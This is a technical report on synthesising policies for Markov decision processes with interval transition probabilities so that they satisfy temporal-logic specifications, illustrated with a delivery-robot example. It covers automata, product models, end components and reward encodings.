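# Synthesising policies that satisfy temporal-logic specifications when transition probabilities are uncertain

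## Decision models, temporal logic and uncertain probabilities

A delivery robot on one floor of an office building must fetch a parcel from the storeroom and take it to an office along a slippery corridor. On some crossings the robot slides into a stairwell and cannot climb out. From the crossings they have watched, its engineers can say only that the probability of a slide lies between 0.05 and 0.20. They want a rule for driving the robot, and a guaranteed minimum probability that a robot following this rule will deliver the parcel and never enter the stairwell, wherever in that range the true slide probability lies.

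The general form of this task is to synthesise a policy that satisfies a temporal-logic specification when transition probabilities are uncertain. It draws on two research traditions. Operations research and artificial intelligence provide the model of decisions under chance and the practice of planning for the worst case. Formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave as required, provides the language the engineers use to specify what the robot must do.

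### The model and its runs

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function that gives, for every state $s$ and every action $a$ available in $s$, a probability distribution $P(s,a)$ over next states. The robot can be modelled with four states: dock, storeroom, office and stairwell. From the dock it drives to the storeroom and always arrives. In the storeroom it has two actions: take the corridor or take a longer route over a loading ramp. The ramp is dry but passes the same stairwell, and the chance of ending up there is 0.10, estimated from years of records. In the office the robot can wait or drive back to the storeroom through the corridor. Once in the stairwell, it stays there.

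Requirements usually refer to facts that hold in some states but not others, rather than to states by name. A labelling function records which facts hold in each state. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, call these facts atomic propositions, meaning true-or-false statements that do not break down into simpler ones. Here the storeroom has the label *pickup*, the office *dropoff* and the stairwell *hazard*, while the dock has none. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and the labels of those states, in order, form the run's trace.

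A policy resolves the choices in an MDP. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from finite histories to distributions over actions, so it can depend on everything that has happened so far and can choose actions at random. A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Once the policy is fixed, only random transitions and any random choices by the policy remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls the induced chain. In general the chain's states are whole histories, but under a memoryless policy they are just the states of the MDP, so the chain is finite.

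The chain assigns the set of all runs that begin with a given finite prefix $s_0 s_1 \ldots s_n$ a probability equal to the product of the transition probabilities along that prefix. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these values uniquely to all the more complicated sets of runs that a specification can describe. If the slide probability were exactly 0.08, the policy "take the corridor, then wait in the office" would produce the run dock, storeroom, office, office, … with probability 0.92 and the run that ends in the stairwell with probability 0.08.

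### Specifications of runs and of states

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "and" and two temporal operators. X φ ("next") holds at a position of the run if φ holds at the following position. φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position and φ holds at every position from now until just before that one. F φ ("eventually") abbreviates *true* U φ, and G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position.

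The robot's task is

F(pickup ∧ F dropoff) ∧ G ¬hazard.

The formula is true of a run if the robot is in the storeroom at some point, eventually reaches the office from then on, and is never in the stairwell. The run dock, storeroom, office, office, … satisfies it. In the run dock, storeroom, office, stairwell, stairwell, …, the robot delivers the parcel but slides into the stairwell after setting off back through the corridor. This run satisfies the first half of the formula but violates the second, because the robot must still avoid the stairwell after delivery.

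Small differences in a formula change the task. The one above allows the robot to visit the office before it has the parcel, provided it returns later; adding ¬dropoff U pickup would forbid that. Writing ¬G hazard instead of G ¬hazard would require only that the robot be outside the stairwell at some moment, which is true of every run that starts at the dock. Nesting the operators gives requirements that cannot be decided from any finite part of a run. For example, GF kitchen requires the robot to visit the kitchen infinitely often. Tumova and colleagues use it as part of a surveillance task for a mobile robot that must also stay within range of a wireless router. One of the two paths they draw for that robot violates the specification because it briefly leaves the range.

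Every LTL formula expresses an ω-regular property, which is a property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. The converse is false, since no LTL formula over *p* alone expresses the ω-regular property "*p* holds at every second position, whatever happens in between". Most of the theory addresses ω-regular properties directly because the algorithms work on automata.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced, includes probability bounds in its formulas. Its central operator, $\mathcal{P}_I(\Phi)$, holds in a state if the probability that a run from that state satisfies $\Phi$ lies in the interval $I$ (Zimmermann, 2023, *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics*). A PCTL formula is true or false of a state, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a run. PCTL formulas can also nest probability bounds. For example, $\mathcal{P}_{\geq 0.9}(\mathrm{F}\,\mathcal{P}_{\geq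 0.99}(\mathrm{G}\,\neg \mathit{hazard}))$ requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reach some state from which it stays out of the stairwell with probability at least 0.99. However, every temporal operator in PCTL needs a probability operator directly in front of it, so PCTL cannot express the robot's task as written, with one "eventually" inside another.

### Probabilities known only to lie in a set

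The engineers do not have the number 0.08. What they have is an uncertainty set: for each state and action, the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of next-state distributions they consider possible. An interval MDP describes such sets by a lower bound $\underline{P}$ and an upper bound $\overline{P}$ on each transition probability, so that

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a)=\Big\{p \;:\; \underline{P}(s,a,s')\le p(s')\le \overline{P}(s,a,s') \text{ for all } s',\ \textstyle\sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Big\}.$$

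The set is nonempty only if the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds sum to at least 1. On the corridor, the interval is [0.05, 0.20] for the stairwell and [0.80, 0.95] for the office. On the ramp, each interval contains a single value. Intervals are the most common description, but there are others. An $L_1$ set, for example, puts a single error margin around a whole estimated distribution instead of one around each of its entries.

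MDPs with uncertainty sets are called robust MDPs. In "robust temporal logic", however, "robust" can also refer to graded satisfaction of a formula, as in the logics with five truth values that Zimmermann studies.

Worst-case analysis models the uncertainty as an opponent called nature. At each step, the policy picks an action, then nature sees it and picks a distribution from the uncertainty set for that state and action, aiming to make the specification fail. Both may base their choices on the whole history. The worst case can depend on whether nature sees the action before choosing. In a small example by Suilen and colleagues, two actions at the same state share one unknown probability, and the lowest expected reward nature can force is 55 if it sees the action first and 75 if it does not.

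Uncertainty is rectangular if nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at another. Interval MDPs are rectangular by construction. This assumption may not hold in the robot's building, because the routes to and from the office cross the same wet floor. A rectangular model lets nature set the slide probability to 0.20 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, although a real floor might never behave like that. This extra freedom can only lower the worst-case probability of satisfying the specification, so a guarantee from the rectangular model remains correct but may be needlessly pessimistic.

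Nature may also choose the transition probabilities again at every visit to the same state and action, which is called dynamic uncertainty. This is the default in the rest of the report. Static uncertainty, under which nature fixes the probabilities once, is always named explicitly.

The last assumption is that the uncertainty is graph-preserving, meaning that each transition is possible either in every admissible model or in none. For intervals, this means that a transition with an upper bound above 0 also has a lower bound above 0, a condition that Bahmani and colleagues call stability. The corridor's intervals meet this condition. If the engineers had written [0, 0.20] for the slide, the robot could slide in some admissible models but not in others. Two papers on "interval MDPs" may be about different objects, because Suilen and colleagues include the condition in their definition of an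 interval MDP, whereas Bahmani and colleagues treat the models that meet it as a special class.

### The synthesis problem

Write φ for the specification, π for a policy, θ for a strategy of nature and $\Pr^{\pi,\theta}(\varphi)$ for the probability that a run satisfies φ when the two play against each other. The guaranteed probability of π is the infimum of this quantity over all θ. Synthesis looks for the policy that makes it as large as possible:

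$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{\theta}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi,\theta}(\varphi).$$

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, use this expression as the definition of a state's value.

If the robot takes the corridor and then waits, the worst-case slide probability is 0.20, so the guaranteed probability is 0.80. If it takes the ramp and then waits, the transition probabilities are fixed, and the guaranteed probability is 0.90. If it shuttles between the rooms forever, the guaranteed probability is 0, because every crossing has a slide probability of at least 0.05 and the robot therefore eventually slides with probability 1. The ramp gives the best guarantee. An engineer who trusted a point estimate of 0.08 for the corridor's slide probability would have chosen the corridor, expecting 0.92 but with a guarantee of only 0.80.

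Finding the best guaranteed probability is an optimisation question. Engineers often have a required level $p$ in mind, and then they only need to answer the threshold question of whether some policy guarantees at least $p$. For the robot, some policy guarantees 0.85, but none guarantees 0.95. Setting a threshold leaves room to pursue other aims among the policies that meet it. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) seek a policy that steers a simulated car past unsafe regions to its goal with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that requirement, keeps the expected control effort low.

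The almost-sure question asks whether some policy guarantees probability 1. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for studying it separately. Some applications require probability 1, such as a randomised scheduler in which every thread must make progress. In others, a lower threshold such as 0.97 is hard to justify if the model is already a simplification. A supremum of 1 does not by itself imply that any single policy attains 1, because a sequence of policies might only approach it. The same paper proves that for ω-regular objectives on robust MDPs, some policy attains 1 whenever the supremum is 1. However, as a 2026 paper by Asadi and colleagues points out, the almost-sure question cannot rank policies when none of them reaches probability 1. Both of the robot's routes fail the almost-sure test, for example,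 so the test does not distinguish 0.80 from 0.90.

### Where the ideas came from

Researchers studied worst-case planning with unknown transition probabilities before they connected it with logic. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) cites 1973 work by Satia and Lave that confined the transition matrix to a polytope chosen in advance, and criticises them and their successors for not explaining how to choose the polytope.

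Research in both formal methods and artificial intelligence introduced intervals for transition probabilities. In formal methods, Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities so that a probabilistic system could be specified before it was built. In one of their interpretations, a specification represents the set of all processes that conform to it. This work led to interval Markov chains. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-checking Markov chains in the presence of uncertainties*, later showed that PCTL formulas can be checked on these chains in polynomial space, whether the uncertainty is static or dynamic. In artificial intelligence, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, put upper and lower bounds on both transition probabilities and rewards.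 They did this to represent unknown parameters and to merge many similar states into one, with intervals covering the differences between them. The same technique is now used to reduce continuous systems to finite models.

The general theory of the worst case dates from the early 2000s. In a report later published in a journal as Iyengar (2005), Iyengar identified rectangularity, a notion he took from economics, as the property that lets the step-by-step recursion of ordinary dynamic programming carry over to the worst case. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently reached a similar recursion and showed that, for uncertainty sets built from likelihood regions or entropy bounds, solving it takes almost the same amount of computation as solving the classical one. Iyengar granted that Nilim and El Ghaoui had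 the computational results first, but objected that in their earlier report they had stated the recursion without proving that its solution is the true worst-case value.

All of this earlier work concerned rewards. In *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012) handled LTL specifications by combining the uncertain MDP with an automaton for the formula and running robust dynamic programming on the result. Their method gets within any chosen ε of the best guaranteed probability of satisfying the formula. Asadi and colleagues published an exact algorithm for the whole ω-regular class in August 2026, describing the problem as open until then.

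## How a specification differs from a reward as the goal

A reward function assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to each action in each state. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted sum $\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A specification applies to the whole run rather than to single steps, and a policy's score is the probability that the run satisfies it. Robust planning began with discounted rewards, and several properties that make it manageable in that setting no longer hold when the goal is a specification.

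### Memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows why history matters with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. From home, the car can drive round the block or go to the station, and from the station it always returns home. Every move succeeds with certainty.

Suppose a memoryless policy sends the car to the station with probability $q$ whenever it is at home. If $q=0$, the car never gets there. If $q>0$, the policy repeats this random choice each time the car is at home, so the car visits the station infinitely often with probability 1. Every memoryless policy therefore satisfies the specification with probability 0. A policy that remembers one bit, whether the car has already been to the station, satisfies it with probability 1.

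A planner that maximises discounted reward can usually ignore history. Suilen and colleagues report that with convex, rectangular uncertainty sets, some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal. For specifications, the automaton supplies the memory a policy needs. Planners add the automaton's state to the MDP's state and look for a memoryless policy on the resulting product model. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) did this for a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid that had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. Their product model had 150 states for the 25 cells, and in some cells the learned policy took different actions depending on the automaton's state.

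### Late success counts in full

Suppose one route reaches the goal in 10 steps with worst-case probability 0.99, and another reaches it in 2 steps with worst-case probability 0.80. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, their discounted values are

$$0.9^{10}\times 0.99\approx 0.35 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{2}\times 0.80\approx 0.65.$$

A policy that maximises worst-case discounted reward takes the short route, which may fail one time in five, over the safer route, which may fail one time in a hundred, unless the discount factor γ exceeds $(0.80/0.99)^{1/8}\approx 0.974$. If the safer route took 100 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.998.

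Discounting by γ has the same effect as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step, so 0.35 and 0.65 are the probabilities of arriving before that happens. If the robot's battery really did fail with probability 0.1 at every step, discounting would be appropriate and the short route would be the better choice. The formula F goal has no deadline, so a run that arrives after a million steps satisfies it as fully as one that arrives after two. Engineers who care about time have to write a deadline into the formula or change the logic. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) changes the logic by attaching discount factors to the temporal operators. Policies may then need infinite memory, which the paper avoids by giving every operator the same factor.

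### The jump at probability zero

From a certain state, the robot moves to the goal with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The chance that it is still waiting after $k$ steps is $(1-p)^k$. This tends to 0 whenever $p>0$, so the robot eventually arrives with probability 1. If $p=0$, it never arrives. The discounted value $V$ satisfies $V=\gamma\,(p+(1-p)V)$, which gives

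$$V=\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

| $p$ | Probability of ever arriving | Discounted value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As $p$ approaches 0, the discounted value falls smoothly because an arrival after a thousand steps is worth almost nothing, but the probability of ever arriving stays at 1 and drops to 0 only at $p = 0$. The guaranteed probability is therefore 1 if an engineer writes the interval for $p$ as [0.001, 0.2] and 0 if the engineer writes [0, 0.2], although hardly any data set could distinguish the two.

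When the goal is a temporal-logic specification, small errors in the model can make a policy fail completely. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which one action keeps the system safe forever. If two of its transition probabilities change from 1 to $1-\delta$, however small $\delta$ is, every optimal policy takes a different action. Any such policy satisfies the safety specification with probability 0 in the original model. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is close to optimal in the true one.

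The same contrast appears in the equations that planners solve. For a discounted reward under rectangular uncertainty, the worst-case values satisfy

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big\}.$$

If two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, their averages under any fixed distribution $p$ also differ by at most $d$, and so do their infima over the uncertainty set. After multiplication by γ and maximisation over actions, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$. Because the update shrinks all differences in this way whichever transitions are possible, it is a contraction. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess, with an error after $n$ rounds of at most $\gamma^n$ times the initial error.

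When the goal is to maximise the probability of reaching a state, there is no discount factor γ, and the update is no longer guaranteed to shrink differences between value estimates. If the waiting robot's interval is [0, 0.2], the worst case is $p=0$, and the equation becomes $V=V$, which every number between 0 and 1 solves. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0. If the interval is [0.01, 0.2], the worst case is $p=0.01$, and the equation becomes $V=0.01+0.99V$, whose only solution is 1.

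Extra solutions can appear even without uncertainty. If the delivery robot could also wait in the storeroom, where its best route has a guarantee of 0.90, the equation for that state would be $V=\max\{V,\,0.90\}$, which every number from 0.90 to 1 solves. The storeroom with its waiting action is an end component, a set of states and actions within which a run can stay forever. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that end components can trap Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each action's value by trial and error. If all its estimates start at 1 and there is no discounting, it may never lower any of them.

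Planners for specifications therefore analyse the transition graph before they iterate. In the reachability procedure that Suilen and colleagues describe, this analysis fixes the values of some states in advance. The step is unnecessary for discounted reward. If the uncertainty is graph-preserving, one analysis serves for every admissible model. Otherwise, the planner must also consider which transitions nature can remove. For example, Asadi and colleagues (2025) test whether some action gives a step positive probability whatever distribution nature picks.

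### What the number means

A guaranteed probability of 0.90 means that, over many independent deliveries, the robot should satisfy the whole formula at least nine times in ten under any admissible transition probabilities. An expected reward does not give a success rate, because large gains on some runs can offset failures on others.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies for a task in which good events must keep occurring forever. The first always produces a good event every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second produces one at every step; otherwise it fails altogether. If each good event earns a reward of 1, the average reward per step is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second. But the first satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the second with probability only 0.5, so maximising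 average reward selects the policy less likely to satisfy the specification.

A penalty for failure can correct such a ranking, but only if its size is right. Suppose the delivery robot earns 2 for a quick delivery through the corridor, 1 for a slower delivery over the ramp and nothing for staying at the dock, and loses $c$ if it slides into the stairwell. With the worst-case probabilities of the two routes, the corridor is worth $1.6-0.2c$ and the ramp $0.9-0.1c$. If $c$ is below 7, the best policy takes the corridor. If $c$ is above 9, the best policy stays at the dock. Only a penalty between 7 and 9 selects the ramp, which has the best guarantee. To find that range, the engineers need the probabilities they are unsure of.

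The probability of satisfying a specification does not show how soon the successful runs succeed or how badly the others fail, so engineers sometimes want a reward as well.

### Encoding a specification as a reward

A reward can still represent a specification if it can depend on the automaton's state. Alur and colleagues describe the typical approach as building the product model, attaching rewards to its transitions, and applying an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such an algorithm learns from trial runs and does not need the transition probabilities in advance. In several of the methods, it does not need the set of possible transitions either.

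Sadigh and colleagues gave an early version using a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition lists pairs of state sets. A run succeeds if, for some pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. They gave good states a positive reward and bad states a negative one. According to their theorem, if some policy satisfies the formula almost surely, maximising this reward for the right pair finds such a policy, provided that the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. Hahn and colleagues reply that the method can miss optimal policies and underestimate the probability of success. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute such failures to end components in which the run is rejected and to automata with several Rabin pairs.

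Hahn and colleagues instead use a Büchi automaton, which has no bad set to avoid and accepts a run if it makes accepting transitions infinitely often. After each accepting transition, the modified product moves to a special end state with a small probability $1-\zeta$, and the learner maximises the probability of getting there. A run that keeps making accepting transitions reaches the end state with probability 1. A run that makes $k$ of them and then no more violates the specification, but still reaches the end state with probability $1-\zeta^k$. For $k=20$, this probability is 0.88 with $\zeta=0.9$ and 0.02 with $\zeta=0.999$. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) proves that every model has a threshold below 1 such that, for any $\zeta$ above it, maximising a reward derived from this construction also maximises the probability of satisfying the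 Büchi condition.

Bozkurt and colleagues keep the product unchanged and discount at two different rates. Accepting states earn $1-\gamma_B$ and discount what follows by $\gamma_B$, while all other states earn nothing and discount by γ. As γ tends to 1, a policy's value tends to its probability of satisfying the Büchi condition, provided that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ tends to 0. In other words, γ must approach 1 faster than $\gamma_B$. A run that visits an accepting state at every tenth step shows why. Starting from such a state, its return is

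$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^{9}},$$

and it should be 1, because the run satisfies the specification. If both factors are 0.99, it is only 0.10. Raising γ to 0.99999 brings it to 0.99.

### Why a safe discount factor depends on the unknown probabilities

All these encodings have a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the model. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) shows why. A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap between the best probability of success and the next best. The distortion from discounting must be smaller than this gap, which depends on the transition probabilities.

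The waiting robot gives a concrete case. Suppose it can wait for a door that opens with probability $p$ at each step, and so arrive almost surely. It can also take a shortcut that arrives in one step with probability 0.80 and otherwise fails for good. Waiting has the higher discounted value only if

$$p>\frac{0.8\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.8\,\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.9 the door must open with probability above 0.29, at 0.99 above 0.038, and at 0.999 above 0.004. For any fixed γ, a slow enough door gives the shortcut a higher discounted reward. The learning algorithm then converges, with no sign of a problem, to a policy that is optimal for the reward but fails up to one time in five.

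Engineers who have an uncertainty set can choose a safe discount factor more easily than a learner that starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities. In this example, if they know that $p$ is at least 0.01, a discount factor above 0.9975 is safe. In a larger model, they would need a similar bound that covers every policy and every admissible distribution.

According to Alur and colleagues, a common heuristic is to choose a large default value for the discount factor γ. However, the contraction slows as γ approaches 1. To guarantee that the error falls to a tenth of its initial value, a planner needs 22 updates at γ = 0.9 and about 23,000 at γ = 0.9999. The difficulty that graph analysis handles directly therefore reappears as slow convergence.

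Setting a discount factor to exactly 1 removes one source of distortion, but the simple contraction argument then no longer applies. Xuan and Wang (2024) study the two-factor reward under this setting in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*. They prove that the error still shrinks over several updates taken together, so dynamic programming converges exponentially fast to the true values. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) also rely on a factor of 1 in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*. Their automaton has several accepting sets, and the learner earns a reward for visiting each set but no further reward for the same set until it has visited the others. They reply to a published counterexample that it leaves out two features of their method, which learns in episodes and allows γ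 = 1.

### Which specifications a reward can express

Rewards that depend only on the current state and action cannot express every task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study three ways of stating a task, including orderings of policies and of trajectories. For each, they find environments and tasks that no such reward captures. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward whenever one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when such rewards can express tasks in three classes: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks.

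Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the entire history, can replace "eventually reach the goal" in a way that preserves optimal policies for all transition probabilities. As in the slow-door example, once the reward and γ are fixed, they choose probabilities that make the certain route so slow that a faster, riskier one scores higher. The same holds for safety specifications. These results are consistent with the encodings above because the parameter in those encodings may depend on the model.

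Average reward per step does better, since no finite delay affects a long-run average. If the goal is to reach a state, a reward of 1 at every step after arrival is enough. Every run that arrives then averages 1, however late it arrives, and the expected average equals the probability of arriving. Alur and colleagues use this to encode reachability and safety exactly. For "*b* holds infinitely often", they prove that no finite machine that reads only the labels of the run can assign suitable average rewards in every model. For any such machine, there is a run in which *b* holds infinitely often, but so rarely that its average reward is lower than that of a run in which *b* always holds. A policy that is certain to produce the first run can then have a lower expected average reward than one that produces the second with probability less than 1.

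This left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions would succeed. Le and colleagues show that it does for every ω-regular specification. Their machine tracks the automaton's state and looks for end components whose runs satisfy the specification. It designates one action in each state of such a component and gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the run stays inside and follows the designated actions. If nobody knows in advance which transitions are possible, the machine records those it has seen and revises the components as new ones appear, which can make it exponentially large. Memory is essential because, in the petrol-station example, a reward without it gives the same long-run average to one visit as to none.

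Le and colleagues also prove that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best probability of success. Alur and colleagues show that discounted rewards cannot offer such a guarantee for safety. For any encoding of safety as a discounted reward that works step by step and without knowledge of the probabilities, there is a model in which a policy with nearly optimal reward is not nearly optimal for safety. The two results are consistent because the best average reward, like the best probability of satisfying a specification, can jump when a transition probability reaches zero. Le and colleagues find optimal policies by solving discounted problems with the discount factor γ ever closer to 1. Each discounted problem can be solved to a chosen accuracy with a bounded number of samples, but no such bound exists for the whole procedure, because average rewards and LTL do not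 allow one when the transition probabilities are unknown.

These difficulties largely disappear for specifications of finite runs. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reward only at the end of the run, based on whether the automaton accepts, and proves that this recovers the probability of satisfaction. Tasks that continue indefinitely have no final step to reward. For these tasks, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues the work on average rewards.

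These encodings were built for one unknown model, not for the worst case over a set of models. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that ω-regular objectives have received much less attention than rewards in robust models, and that existing model-free learning algorithms for robust MDPs do not guarantee correct results. One exact link to rewards still holds in the worst case. Asadi and colleagues (2025) observe that deciding whether a policy can reach a goal almost surely in a robust MDP reduces to computing the long-run average reward of a robust MDP of the same size.

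## Turning a specification into a set of states to reach

Planners reduce questions about an LTL formula to the simpler question of how likely a run is to reach a given set of states. They build an automaton for the formula, combine it with the MDP, and find the regions of the combined model where a run can go on satisfying the formula forever. The states in those regions become the set to reach.

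### An automaton for the delivery task

An automaton for infinite traces has finitely many states, a starting state and a transition function δ. At each step it reads the labels of the MDP's current state and moves to a next state. For the robot's task, F(pickup ∧ F dropoff) ∧ G ¬hazard, four automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | Progress so far | no label | *pickup* | *dropoff* | *hazard* |
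|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (start) | no parcel yet | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_1$ | parcel on board | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_2$ | parcel delivered | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | robot has been in the stairwell | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |

The four right-hand columns give the next state for each label in the building. A room with both *pickup* and *dropoff* would need another column, with a move from $q_0$ straight to $q_2$, because the formula allows delivery at the same position as pickup.

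On the run dock, storeroom, office, office, …, the automaton reads no label, then *pickup*, then *dropoff* forever. It passes through $q_0, q_0, q_1, q_2, q_2, \ldots$ and stays in $q_2$. If the robot instead heads back through the corridor after one step in the office and slides, the automaton passes through $q_0, q_0, q_1, q_2, q_3, q_3, \ldots$. Both runs visit $q_2$, so a single visit is not enough for success. The automaton accepts a run if it visits $q_2$ infinitely often.

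### Büchi, Rabin and parity acceptance

That test is a Büchi condition with $q_2$ as the only accepting state. The robot's automaton is deterministic because each state and label determine exactly one next state. Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, such as FG dropoff, which requires the robot to eventually stay in the office forever.

Suppose there were such an automaton. If it reads only *dropoff*, it must eventually visit an accepting state, because a trace consisting only of *dropoff* satisfies the formula. After that visit, let it read one empty label, followed by *dropoff* until it visits an accepting state again, and repeat. Its only run on this trace visits accepting states infinitely often, so it accepts a trace in which the robot keeps leaving the office.

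Rabin and parity conditions avoid this problem. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs $(G_i, B_i)$ of good and bad sets of states. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. A parity condition gives each state a number, and a run succeeds if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For FG dropoff, two states suffice. The automaton enters *in* when it reads *dropoff* and *out* when it reads anything else. The Rabin condition is the single pair ({*in*}, {*out*}), and the parity condition gives *in* the number 2 and *out* the number 3. If the robot leaves the office infinitely often, the highest number that occurs infinitely often is 3, so the run fails.

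A Büchi condition is a parity condition that uses only the numbers 1 and 2. A parity condition is a Rabin condition with one pair for each even number $k$, where $G$ contains the states numbered $k$ and $B$ those with higher numbers. Every ω-regular property has a deterministic parity automaton. Conventions differ between papers. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) uses the lowest recurring number to decide whether a run is accepted. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) puts the set to avoid, here $B$, before the other set in each Rabin pair.

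### The product model

A state of the product model is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the state of the MDP and $q$ is the automaton's state before it reads the labels $L(s)$. The actions in $(s,q)$ are those of $s$. Action $a$ in $(s,q)$ can lead only to pairs whose automaton state is $\delta(q,L(s))$. The transition to such a pair with MDP state $s'$ has the lower bound $\underline{P}(s,a,s')$ and the upper bound $\overline{P}(s,a,s')$, while all other pairs have probability 0. The robot's product has 16 pairs, of which the robot can reach eight. These are the transitions that matter for delivery:

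| Product state | Action | Next product states |
|---|---|---|
| (dock, $q_0$) | drive | (storeroom, $q_0$): 1 |
| (storeroom, $q_0$) | corridor | (office, $q_1$): [0.80, 0.95]; (stairwell, $q_1$): [0.05, 0.20] |
| (storeroom, $q_0$) | ramp | (office, $q_1$): 0.90; (stairwell, $q_1$): 0.10 |
| (office, $q_1$) | wait | (office, $q_2$): 1 |
| (office, $q_1$) | drive back | (storeroom, $q_2$): [0.80, 0.95]; (stairwell, $q_2$): [0.05, 0.20] |
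| (office, $q_2$) | wait | (office, $q_2$): 1 |

The product has the same intervals as the original MDP. Since $s$ and $q$ determine the automaton's next state, each possible next state $s'$ of the MDP appears in exactly one next pair. The product's uncertainty set is therefore a copy of $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ with each $s'$ replaced by its pair. This holds for uncertainty sets of any shape, including intervals and $L_1$ sets. If the original model is graph-preserving, so is the product.

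Bahmani and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every strategy of nature, the probability of an accepting run in the product equals the probability that the original model produces a trace the automaton accepts. In the product, nature may choose different probabilities at (office, $q_1$) and (office, $q_2$). This gives it no more power than it has in the original model under dynamic uncertainty, but it does under static uncertainty. For learning, Sadigh and colleagues use each observed transition to update the estimates for every product state with the same MDP state, so a larger automaton does not leave less data for each estimate.

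### Accepting end components

Every run of a finite product eventually visits only states that it visits infinitely often. Only these recurring states affect acceptance, so a planner must find which sets of states can recur together. An end component consists of a set of states $T$ and at least one action for each state in $T$, such that none of these actions can lead out of $T$ and every state in $T$ can reach every other using only these actions.

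De Alfaro proved in 1997 that end components are exactly the sets of states and actions that can recur forever in an ordinary MDP. As *Revelations* (2024) restates the theorem, each end component has a policy that, when started inside it, visits exactly its states and uses exactly its actions infinitely often with probability 1. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability 1.

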